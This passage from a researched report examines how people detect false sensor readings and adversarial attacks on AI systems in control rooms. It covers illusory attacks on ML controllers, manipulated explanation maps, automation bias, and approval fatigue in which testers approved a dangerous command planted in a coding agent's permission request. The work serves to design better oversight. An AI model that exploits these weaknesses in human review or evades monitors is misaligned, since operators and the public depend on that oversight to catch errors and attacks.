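| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| MNP | Not tested | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The students wrongly flagged a third of the clips with no attack as suspicious. They flagged the illusory attacks about as often, but caught more than 80% of the cruder attacks.

The reported percentages fit nine students better than ten. Each student judged six clips of each kind per system, so ten students should give 60 answers for each entry in the first two columns, but 31.5% matches 17 answers out of 54 and no whole number out of 60. The printed margins of error are all one-third of their percentages, so they don't show how much the students differed. If we treat all the answers as independent, the true difference between illusory attacks and no attack could be anywhere from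 about 14 points lower to 11 points higher. The students may have had a slight ability to spot illusory attacks that the study was too small to detect.

The test also differs from control-room work in ways that could make detection harder or easier. The students had no experience of the systems, no other instruments and very little time, since the cart clips were only ten frames long. An operator with years at the same plant has all three. But the students knew they were looking for a difference. The attacker also had a perfect model of a toy system and controlled every input to the controller, which is much harder to achieve in a working plant. The study supports the logic of the tank example but doesn't show how often operators would notice false readings.

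### Pilots and false signals

The most informative test of professionals comes from aviation. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues recruited 30 pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320 for *A View from the Cockpit* (2020). Each pilot made four simulator flights of about half an hour. The first was for practice, and each of the others included an attack that used false radio signals against one safety-related system. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyberattacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

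One attack closely resembles a falsified sensor reading. When an aircraft lands, a radio beam called the glideslope guides it down at an angle of 3 degrees. The researchers moved the beam's touchdown point 2,050 metres along the runway, which put the aircraft too high by

2,050 × tan 3° ≈ 107 metres.

The instruments looked normal because the aircraft was exactly on the false path, and no alarm sounded. All 30 pilots still realised that something was wrong. Four corrected their height by eye and landed, and the other 26 broke off the approach.

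Lights beside the runway helped pilots notice the attack. A pilot on the right path sees two red and two white lights, and a pilot who is too high sees more white ones. The lights don't depend on the radio beam, so pilots can use them to check it, but only once the lights are visible. Many pilots told Smith and colleagues that everything had seemed fine until the lights came into view. On average, those who broke off the approach did so at 930 feet (about 280 metres), little more than a minute before touchdown. In thick fog they would have had even less time.

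The pilots then differed in how much of the landing system they trusted. For the next approach, nine used satellite navigation and eight kept using the landing system's left-right guidance, which was still accurate. Six flew by eye, two relied on guidance from a radar controller and one used a different radio beacon. These differences did no harm here, but they would matter in a control room where several people have to act on the same understanding of the plant's condition.

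The other two attacks raised false warnings about dangers that did not exist. In one, the ground proximity system told pilots to pull up shortly before landing. Twenty of the 30 climbed away the first time, and ten landed regardless, several of them because they could see the ground clearly. By the end, 18 pilots had landed with the alarm still active and 12 had switched the system off. (These counts come from the study's record of actions. A later passage implies that 18 switched it off.)

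In the other attack, non-existent aircraft repeatedly triggered the collision avoidance system, which orders pilots to climb or descend. Most pilots worked out that the aircraft were false because air traffic controllers couldn't see them and the orders came far too often. Pilots said they normally get one a year at most. But the rules require pilots to obey, and all but one did so for as long as the system gave orders. After an average of 4.5 orders, pilots began to reduce the system's sensitivity. In total 26 did so, and 11 of those switched it off completely.

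An operator who recognises false warnings can still respond to them in a way that helps an attacker. An attacker who can't hide a danger may still be able to trigger so many false warnings that the operator disables the safety system, and then attack while it is off. At a water plant, an attacker might create a series of false mismatches between two turbidity meters until someone tells the software to ignore the second one. An operator could guard against this by requiring a second person to approve such a change and by making it expire at the end of the shift.

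These results probably overstate how well people detect attacks. The pilots expected some kind of attack and flew in good conditions. Every flight after the first contained an attack, so the study can't show how often pilots would wrongly distrust a working system. However, the pilots also flew without a second crew member and with unfamiliar controls, which made the task harder than usual, and 26 of the 30 felt that the set-up limited them to some degree. In an earlier simulator experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, pilots identified most of the attacks on navigation and flight management systems but missed some.

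The largest difference between a cockpit and a control room is that a pilot can usually look outside and compare the instruments with the runway, while an operator in a windowless room 20 kilometres from the pump cannot see the equipment to check its readings.

### Operators in simulated nuclear plants

Research on control rooms has mostly consisted of pilot studies. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, by Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) of Sandia National Laboratories, describes a test of one crew of two licensed operators in a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. Over three days, the crew dealt with two kinds of accident in which the reactor lost cooling water through open valves. The indicators were accurate in two of the analysed scenarios, and in four others some of them falsely showed normal conditions.

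The reactor core had enough cooling in every scenario. Contrary to their expectations, the researchers found no clear evidence that the false indicators made the plant less safe, increased the crew's workload or lowered the crew's opinion of its own performance. The crew did notice that some indicators didn't respond correctly to its actions, and joked after one scenario that "it could be a cyber-attack".

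With only one crew, though, finding no difference means little. The crew always did the scenarios with accurate indicators first, when it was still searching for the right panels, so practice may have offset the effect of the false indicators. Automatic protection systems also acted during the scenarios, and Adams and colleagues credit the safe outcome to both the operators and those systems. The same crew might have done worse in a plant where an AI system acts on the false readings and has no separate protection behind it.

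The operators said that their job is to follow the procedure that matches the alarms and indicators, and that diagnosis generally comes after the plant is stable. On the first day they had tried to work out what was happening, but later they went back to following procedures, as they would at work. This keeps a crew from wasting time on theories during an emergency, but it could be hours before anyone asks why a reading looks odd. During a slow attack on water dosing, when no emergency procedure has started, no one might ask at all.

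*Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) summarises a similar pilot study that the Norwegian research institute IFE ran at its laboratory in Halden. The attacker interfered with the control of turbine pressure and froze the pressure readings to hide the effect. Without intervention, the pressure would rise until safety valves opened and the reactor shut down. The operator detected a problem from experience of how the reactor normally behaves and used existing procedures to bring the plant to a safe state, but did not suspect an attack.

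A frozen pressure reading is one of the easier falsifications to notice, because real pressure fluctuates and should respond when the operator changes something. Operators at other plants can therefore check a reading they doubt by making a small, safe change, such as briefly slowing a pump, and seeing whether the reading responds by the right amount. This test will catch an attacker who merely replays old data, but one who simulates the plant well enough can pass it, as in an illusory attack.

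Once the researchers told the operator about a possible attack, the operator began to doubt other readings as well. That doubt is reasonable, but an operator who trusts nothing on the display has no basis for the next decision. Nystad also found that the control room received little information about the state of the plant's computer systems, and that operators and security staff lacked a common language. A validator who suspects a false reading therefore needs to know whom to call and which instruments remain trustworthy.

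Both pilot studies found existing procedures adequate, but Lee, Lee and Seong (2021) argue that the emergency procedures of nuclear plants are insufficient for intentional disruption. Whether procedures are adequate depends partly on the attack. They tell operators which values to check, and this works if the attacker has left enough of those values alone. An attacker who has read the procedure could defeat it by falsifying every value it lists, and neither pilot study reports testing this case.

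Few operators have practised spotting false readings. According to SINTEF (2023), a Norwegian research organisation, air traffic controllers usually get no training on false data because people in the field consider an intrusion into their systems unlikely. Its presentation describes a table-top study with five controllers. Larger exercises don't necessarily measure whether operators notice false data. Piekert, Stelkens-Kobsch and colleagues (2025), in *A human factor–centric validation of a security management system*, presented attack scenarios to 24 staff from hospitals, ports, airports, power plants and emergency services. One scenario included false tide levels at a port, but software detected them, and the researchers asked participants what they thought of the software.

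Better evidence may come from an experiment planned at the Polytechnic University of Turin. *Psychophysiological Assessment of Acute Stress in Control Room Operators During Cyberattack Conditions* (Adeboboye, Amazu and colleagues, 2026) describes how students and staff will run a simulated formaldehyde plant while an attacker alters process values twice in each of three scenarios. Participants will be able to call maintenance, management or the cyber team, so the researchers could see whether they mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. The experiment will also measure heart rate and other signs of stress. Students can't replace experienced operators, but even their results would be an advance, since none of these studies reports how often operators notice false readings.

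### What exposed false displays in practice

The following cases are relevant because control room operators faced the same problem as a validator whose display is wrong, although none of the cases involved an attack on machine learning.

The Stuxnet worm hid its sabotage of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility by imitating normal operation on the control-room displays. Adams and colleagues call this deception crucial, because such an attack works only if operators see no need to intervene. Staff could see that centrifuges were failing, but such failures can have many causes. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found the worm in June 2010 while investigating a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. Analysts then needed months to work out its purpose.

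At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the false impression came from poor design. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. High temperatures in the pipe behind the valve were evidence of the leak, but the crew attributed them to an older, minor one. Hall, Joe and Miyake (2023) attribute the partial meltdown to inadequate instruments compounded by human error, since the operators failed to recognise the loss of coolant despite alarms and other warnings. After more than two hours, a supervisor who had just come on shift suspected the valve and had another valve in the same line closed.

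The accident shows that separate evidence is useless if people fit it to what they already believe. Someone who arrives without the crew's assumptions may read the same instruments differently. A plant could therefore ask a colleague who has not followed the event to review a suspicious case, and show that colleague the raw readings before the crew's explanation.

A third case is a false alarm around Chernobyl, where monitoring stations reported a jump in radiation after Russian forces entered the area in February 2022. Most reports suggested that vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil. Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* describes an analysis that rejected this explanation because disturbed soil could not have produced the reported values at those places and times, and data from a second network did not support it either. The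 analysis suggests that someone may have manipulated the data but does not prove it. The physical limits and the second network together cast doubt on the readings, and neither check required access to the suspect monitors.

### What makes a second source independent

The alternative sensors that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend help only if the attacker can't reach them by the same route as the main ones. Four kinds of separation matter:

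- **Sensor.** Two turbidity meters fed by one sampling pipe will both be wrong if someone blocks the pipe or runs clean water into it. The second meter needs its own sampling point.
- **Path.** If both signals pass through one controller or network, an intruder there can change both. The validator should be able to read the second value on a separate display or at the instrument itself.
- **Power.** An attacker who cuts a shared power supply removes both readings at once. A battery or a purely mechanical gauge avoids this.
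- **Administrator.** If one account or one vendor's remote connection can change the settings of both devices, a single stolen password defeats the comparison.

The benefit of separation is easy to calculate for an invented case. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying either source. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of falsifying both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose that in half of the successful attacks on the first source, the attacker uses an administrator account that also controls the second. The chance of falsifying both becomes

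0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%.

The plant paid for two instruments but lost most of the benefit because they share one account. The runway lights in the pilot study show that two sources of information don't always need to be completely separate. The same airport may well maintain both the lights and the radio beam, but the simulated attacker transmitted from outside and had no access to either. A shared administrator would be the weak point if an attacker had stolen that administrator's password.

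In *Possible measures for the safety of process plants*, Baldissone, Fissore and colleagues (2025) apply similar conditions to a *digital twin*, a simulation that runs alongside the plant and predicts what its readings should be. They recommend giving the twin its own sensors and data collection, and treating any values it takes from the control system as less reliable. When prediction and measurement differ, the control-room operator investigates, with help from field staff if necessary. Baldissone and colleagues also point to mechanical devices such as pressure relief valves, which a cyberattack can't alter. These devices prevent the worst outcome but still cause some disruption to the plant when they act.

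The table compares the options for a plant like the one with the tank. The delays and costs are rough estimates because none of the studies above measured them.

| Source | Delay | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge on the equipment, read by staff | 5 to 30 minutes on site, hours at a remote site | Little equipment, staff time for every reading | Covers only the moment of the visit |
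| Hand-drawn sample | 10 to 45 minutes | Test equipment and staff time | Too slow for fast processes |
| Phone call to a neighbouring site or customer | 2 to 10 minutes | Almost nothing | The other person may rely on the same data |
| Second sensor with its own cable, power and display | Seconds | Thousands of dollars, plus calibration | Someone may later connect it to the main network |
| Digital twin with its own sensors | Seconds to minutes | Highest, because engineers must keep the model up to date | Errors in the model cause false alarms |
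| Relief valve or overflow pipe | None | Low to moderate, plus inspection | Acts only at the limit and may waste water |

The cheapest choice depends on how often the operator wants to check. If a walk to the river takes a technician half an hour at 60 dollars an hour, each reading costs 30 dollars. Four a day cost about 44,000 dollars a year and still leave six-hour gaps. If a second meter costs 10,000 dollars to install, lasts ten years and needs 2,000 dollars of upkeep a year, it averages 3,000 dollars a year, the same as 100 walks. The meter is cheaper beyond about two checks a week, and it is much faster. An occasional walk is still worthwhile because it can reveal that both meters are wrong.

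Acting on a doubt costs money too. The pilots' safe response to a suspicious glideslope was to climb away and try again. By Smith and colleagues' figures, the fuel for this cost about 216 dollars for a Boeing 737 and 721 dollars for a larger 777 at early 2019 prices. Diverting to another airport costs an airline between 10,000 and 80,000 pounds, according to a UK Civil Aviation Authority estimate they cite. A cheap way to pause makes it easier to act on a suspicion. A water plant has one if it can draw on a full reservoir for a few hours while someone tests the river, and a hospital may have one if it can repeat a scan on another machine.

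When two sources disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. If the main turbidity meter reads 4 units and the second reads 40, the validator needs a rule to follow until someone finds the fault. The operator can decide in advance to use the source with better separation, or to use whichever reading leads to the less dangerous action until a hand-drawn sample shows which is right. For turbidity, acting on the higher reading will often be the less dangerous mistake, since it wastes some coagulant if the reading is false, although too large a dose can also spoil treatment. Clearly marking the separate instruments on the plant's drawings and on the equipment helps an operator who has stopped trusting the display find them.

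## What happens when attacks are rare and the AI is usually right?

A validator at a utility may see one attack a month among thousands of harmless alerts, and the AI system that sends the alerts is nearly always right. Three separate effects can then make the validator catch a smaller share of attacks than the earlier experiments suggest. The table applies these effects to a guard who reviews pictures from a substation fence.

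| Effect | What drives it | What happens to the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity effect | How seldom attacks appear | After thousands of harmless pictures, the guard wants stronger evidence before raising an alarm |
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | The guard catches less in the third hour than in the first |
| Automation bias | What the AI reports | The guard accepts the label "animal" but would have said "person" without the AI |

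These effects can occur together but need different remedies. A shorter shift, for example, may help a tired guard, but it doesn't make attacks more common or the AI's answer less persuasive.

### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2007 with X-ray images of baggage. People missed 20% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did.

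Professionals show the same effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rays. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the forbidden items were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

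*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common. The cancers were equally hard to see both times, but the readers knew that the second session was a test, which may also have helped them find more.

The effect may be larger for types of target that almost never appear. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so rarity alone may not explain the gap. A new kind of attack is likewise both rare and unfamiliar to the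 validator.

### Why rarity changes the threshold

A person who misses more targets may have become worse at seeing them, or may simply want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It treats each input as giving the person some amount of evidence for an attack. For clean inputs the amount varies around 0, and for adversarial inputs it varies around *d*′, in both cases with a standard deviation of 1. *d*′ is the person's sensitivity, or ability to tell the two kinds apart. The person raises an alarm when the evidence exceeds a threshold *k*, so that

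miss rate = Φ(*k* − *d*′) and false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*k*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

Suppose a screener has a sensitivity of 2. With a threshold of 1.16, the screener misses 20% of weapons and wrongly stops 12% of harmless bags. Raising the threshold to 1.90 increases the miss rate to 46% and reduces wrongful stops to 3%. A shift in threshold can therefore produce the miss rates of the 2007 experiment without any change in sensitivity.

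With the higher threshold, the screener also makes fewer mistakes in total but misses more weapons, which is the dangerous kind of mistake. If 20 of 1,000 bags contain a weapon, the lower threshold leads to 4 missed weapons and 121 false alarms, and the higher one to 9 missed weapons and 28 false alarms.

The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

*k* = *d*′/2 + ln((1 − *b*) / (*b* × *R*)) / *d*′.

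Here *b* is the base rate of attacks among the inputs the person sees, and *R* is the harm from a miss divided by the harm from a false alarm. If half of the inputs are attacks and both errors are equally harmful, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages. If one input in 50 is an attack, the halfway threshold is best only when a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. For one attack in 12,600 alerts, as in the earlier workload example, a miss would have to do about 12,600 times as much harm. A miss may well be that harmful when it affects a town's drinking water, but a validator's threshold also depends on how often attacks have turned up before.

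*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean the average is too high. Most experiments set the low target rate between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%, so there is little evidence about rates as low as the rate of attacks on a utility.

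The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of correct "no target" answers strengthens people's expectation that the next picture will be harmless too. A validator who seldom learns the outcome of a case may therefore shift less than these participants did. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count milder cases as targets, which would lead a validator to raise more false alarms.

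Telling people to slow down is unlikely to solve the problem. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including forced delays and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. They also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they made people more willing to report a target. Planting test items is a related idea, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* it did no better than having two people read each scan.

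Some misses are accidental. A person who has pressed "clean" several hundred times in a row may press it again before taking in the picture. An undo button is a simple precaution that lets people correct such slips by taking back their last answer.

### Attention over a long watch

The idea that attention fades with time comes from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour. Some rules for airport screeners still require a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

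Evidence from real work is less clear. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers they found did not fall over the course of 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is about two hours of reading at the median of 36 seconds a case.

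During these sessions, the share of women the experts recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, mostly because the experts raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. In part of the study, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain it.

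Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts' thresholds rose as they worked. At the start they recalled so many women that a stricter threshold mainly spared healthy ones. In a Norwegian screening programme, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell by 5%. Whether this drift towards "clean" does harm can therefore depend on how cautious people are when they start.

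Only a few other studies have tested attention in real work. One study of radar operators found a decline and another didn't. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour detected simulated threats as well as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes.

These results apply best to validators who work through a queue, because mammogram readers set their own pace, choose their breaks and always have another case to read. A guard who watches a quiet screen in case something happens is closer to Mackworth's observers. An operator could let validators with a queue decide when to rest, but should be more careful about long watches for those who monitor a quiet screen.

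### Too many alerts

*Alert fatigue* is a broader problem, in which people get more alerts than they can handle well. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) gives it a measurable definition. A team has alert fatigue when its false alarm rate, its drop in decision quality, or the share of alerts nobody decides on exceeds the limit the site sets.

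Tests of individual skill don't measure the share of alerts that expire without a decision, so it is easy to overlook. If a validator catches 80% of the attacks they examine, but 30% of alerts expire undecided, only 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the attacks that raised an alert are stopped, unless the system blocks expired cases automatically.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether false alarms also make people worse at judging individual alerts. Fifty-one participants, mostly students, played junior security analysts. Each alert showed two logins by one user from distant cities, and the participant decided whether to pass it to a senior analyst. One group received 25 real and 25 false alarms, and the other 7 real and 43 false.

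| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms passed on (average) | 78% | 69% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The experiment found no significant difference in how many real alarms people passed on. But with only seven real alarms per person in the second group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also can't show what happens after months of false alarms, because people spent only an hour at a screen.

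The smaller share of real alarms in the second set explains most of the fall from 80% to 33%. The first group passed on an average of 78% of the real alarms and roughly a quarter of the false ones. People with the same skill would pass on about 5.5 real and 11 false alarms from the second set, so only about a third of the alarms they passed on would be real. It is harder to explain why participants in the second group spent an average of 21 seconds on each alarm, compared with 16 in the first, but perhaps they had seen too few real alarms to learn what one looks like.

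Real attacks may have to be much rarer before people get worse at detecting them. The same paper describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer. The effect appeared when 99% of the emails were harmless, which is closer to a utility's situation.

People also adjust their responses to how reliable they believe an alarm is. In several experiments, operators who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of its alarms. An operator who did the same when only one alert in thousands was real would ignore nearly all of them. Operators who could not check an alarm tended to respond to every alarm or none. An alert should therefore come with evidence the validator can check quickly, such as the reading from a second turbidity meter.

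### Accepting a wrong answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much. It leads to errors of *commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert. Most experiments measure errors of commission.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

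| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, AI right | Correct ratings, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was incorrect. The study compared this with their accuracy when the suggestion was correct, not with their accuracy working alone, so some of the gap probably reflects help from correct suggestions on difficult images.

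*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower measure that avoids this problem. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The researchers counted only cases in which an expert was right alone but switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The rate was about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

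Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians whose model gave wrong advice on three of six cases scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given only correct advice. If the wrong advice affected scores only on those three cases, it lowered them by about 23 percentage points.

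Other groups followed incorrect AI advice less often. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public did so in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. The rates vary widely across these experiments partly because the researchers counted different things and some tasks were harder to do without help, so none of the rates can be used to forecast what would happen in a control room.

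The effort needed to check or correct an AI's answer also affects whether people accept it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. If approving a dose takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, the screen encourages approval. An operator who wants explanations could ask for them as often after approvals as after rejections.

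One trial in ordinary clinical work found less evidence of deference. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who hadn't, and could not reliably tell them apart. This suggests that the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot. It doesn't show whether they would have noticed wrong advice, because the comparison didn't depend on the chatbot making mistakes.

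The wrong answers in these experiments were either ordinary model errors or errors chosen by the researchers. An attacker can choose a plausible-looking error and wait until staff trust the system, so validators may defer to the wrong answer at least as often as participants did in the experiments.

### Who should answer first?

The order in which a validator sees things matters because of *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. Researchers measure the pull of advice with

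weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer. Suppose a technician looks at a photograph of the river and estimates the turbidity at 40 units. The AI, which relies on a falsified sensor, reports 4. If the technician settles on 22, the weight is (22 − 40) / (4 − 40) = 0.5. The attacker has moved the estimate halfway to the false value, even though the technician had good evidence against that value.

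Rosbach and colleagues explain that giving advice half the weight (0.5) is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. In an attack, the advice is no longer well intentioned, but there is no visible sign of this. People give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, but general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI gave it 0.54. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the AI's number had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and time pressure increased its influence.

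A validator who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent judgement. If the validator records an answer before seeing the AI's, software can compare the two and send any disagreement for a cross-check. The record also shows how often the AI changes the validator's mind. It is less certain that answering first helps people resist wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the effect of answering just before seeing the AI's advice, because the experts gave their own estimates at least two weeks earlier.

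Answering first also takes time. In the earlier grid dispatch example, review and action took three of the five minutes available. An unaided estimate that takes another 90 seconds would leave only 30 seconds, and the added time pressure could make the validator rely more on the AI. At 20 reviews a day, an extra minute per review adds about 120 hours a year. The method suits decisions such as coagulant dosing, where staff have hours to respond and can form their own view from a water sample. It works poorly for raw network traffic, which few people can judge unaided.

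### Do explanations help?

An AI system's mistakes might be easier to spot if it gives its reasons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats.

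| Format of the advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed when the explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a reason | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results overall, but the last column doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that it helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it came with almost none. The better results may be due more to correct advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases with this format and 75% with the plain one. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format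 or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. The figures for wrong advice are also based on at most seven cases per format.

The list of five diagnoses copies good clinical practice, in which doctors consider alternatives. But when its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists still followed it most of the time. This is a warning for designers, because a list can look like a thorough investigation even when the correct answer is missing or far down. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

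For images, the usual explanation is a map that highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the model. If an AI labels a picture "animal" and the map highlights an empty patch of gravel, a guard has good reason to doubt the label. But an attacker can manipulate the map too. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) shows an adversarial image whose map reveals the attack and another version whose map hides it. The paper builds on earlier work that changed a classifier's explanation without changing its answer.

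McCoppin and colleagues propose comparing the map with a model of where people would look in the same picture. A mismatch could point to tampering, but these models are also vulnerable to attack. The paper establishes the risk, but it is a research agenda with no results from human users, so it doesn't show how often a false map would mislead someone.

An explanation comes from the same system the attacker may have fooled, so it can't serve as a cross-check. More generally, an attacker may try to deceive the validator as well as the AI.

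### Approving an AI agent's actions

The largest recent data on human approval come from software development. Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal. In its original default mode, it asked for permission before running commands or changing files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

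Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of Claude Code's individual requests for approval, compared with 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve the individual requests by reflex.

The 97% alone doesn't prove that. The share of requests a person approves is

(1 − *b*) × (1 − *F*) + *b* × (1 − *C*),

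where *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *F* is the share of harmless requests the person rejects, and *C* is the share of dangerous ones the person rejects. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects 90% of the dangerous requests and 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97% in total. So does a careless reviewer who rejects 3% of all requests at random, and who catches only 3% of the dangerous ones. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The comparison with plans doesn't settle the matter either, because a user may reject a perfectly safe plan just to get a different design.

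Measuring carelessness requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

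About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that repeated approval becomes a habit. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who answered 50 requests before seeing it may have been hastier from the start. The test also can't separate the three effects in this section, because it combined rare danger, repetitive requests and an assistant that was usually right.

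Anthropic was arguing for its own product when it published these results, because it was about to let the classifier replace most of the requests by default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A plant engineer who approves a valve movement has more to lose and probably receives fewer requests, so 13.6% isn't a good estimate for a control room. The results do show that a mandatory approval step can stop very little, even when the danger is plain to read.

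Some users also avoid the approval step altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the assistant not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. To detect this, a utility would need to log changes to the rules for when approval is required, as well as approvals and rejections.

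Anthropic still advises people to review the assistant's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include many changes at a utility. A utility could have a validator approve a whole plan, such as a night's pumping schedule, and rely on fixed limits for the individual steps. The validator would then get one request instead of dozens of nearly identical ones, and would have time to compare it with the tank levels and the weather.

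## How well do technical filters hold against an attacker who knows them?

People can approve a dangerous action even when the danger is plain to read, so an operator may prefer automatic checks. Most technical filters do well against the attacks their designers tried and much worse against an adaptive attacker, who designs the input to pass the filter. Some filters compare separate measurements or limit what a wrong output can do, so they don't have to recognise the attack, and knowing how they work helps an attacker less.

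### Six kinds of filter

| Filter | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
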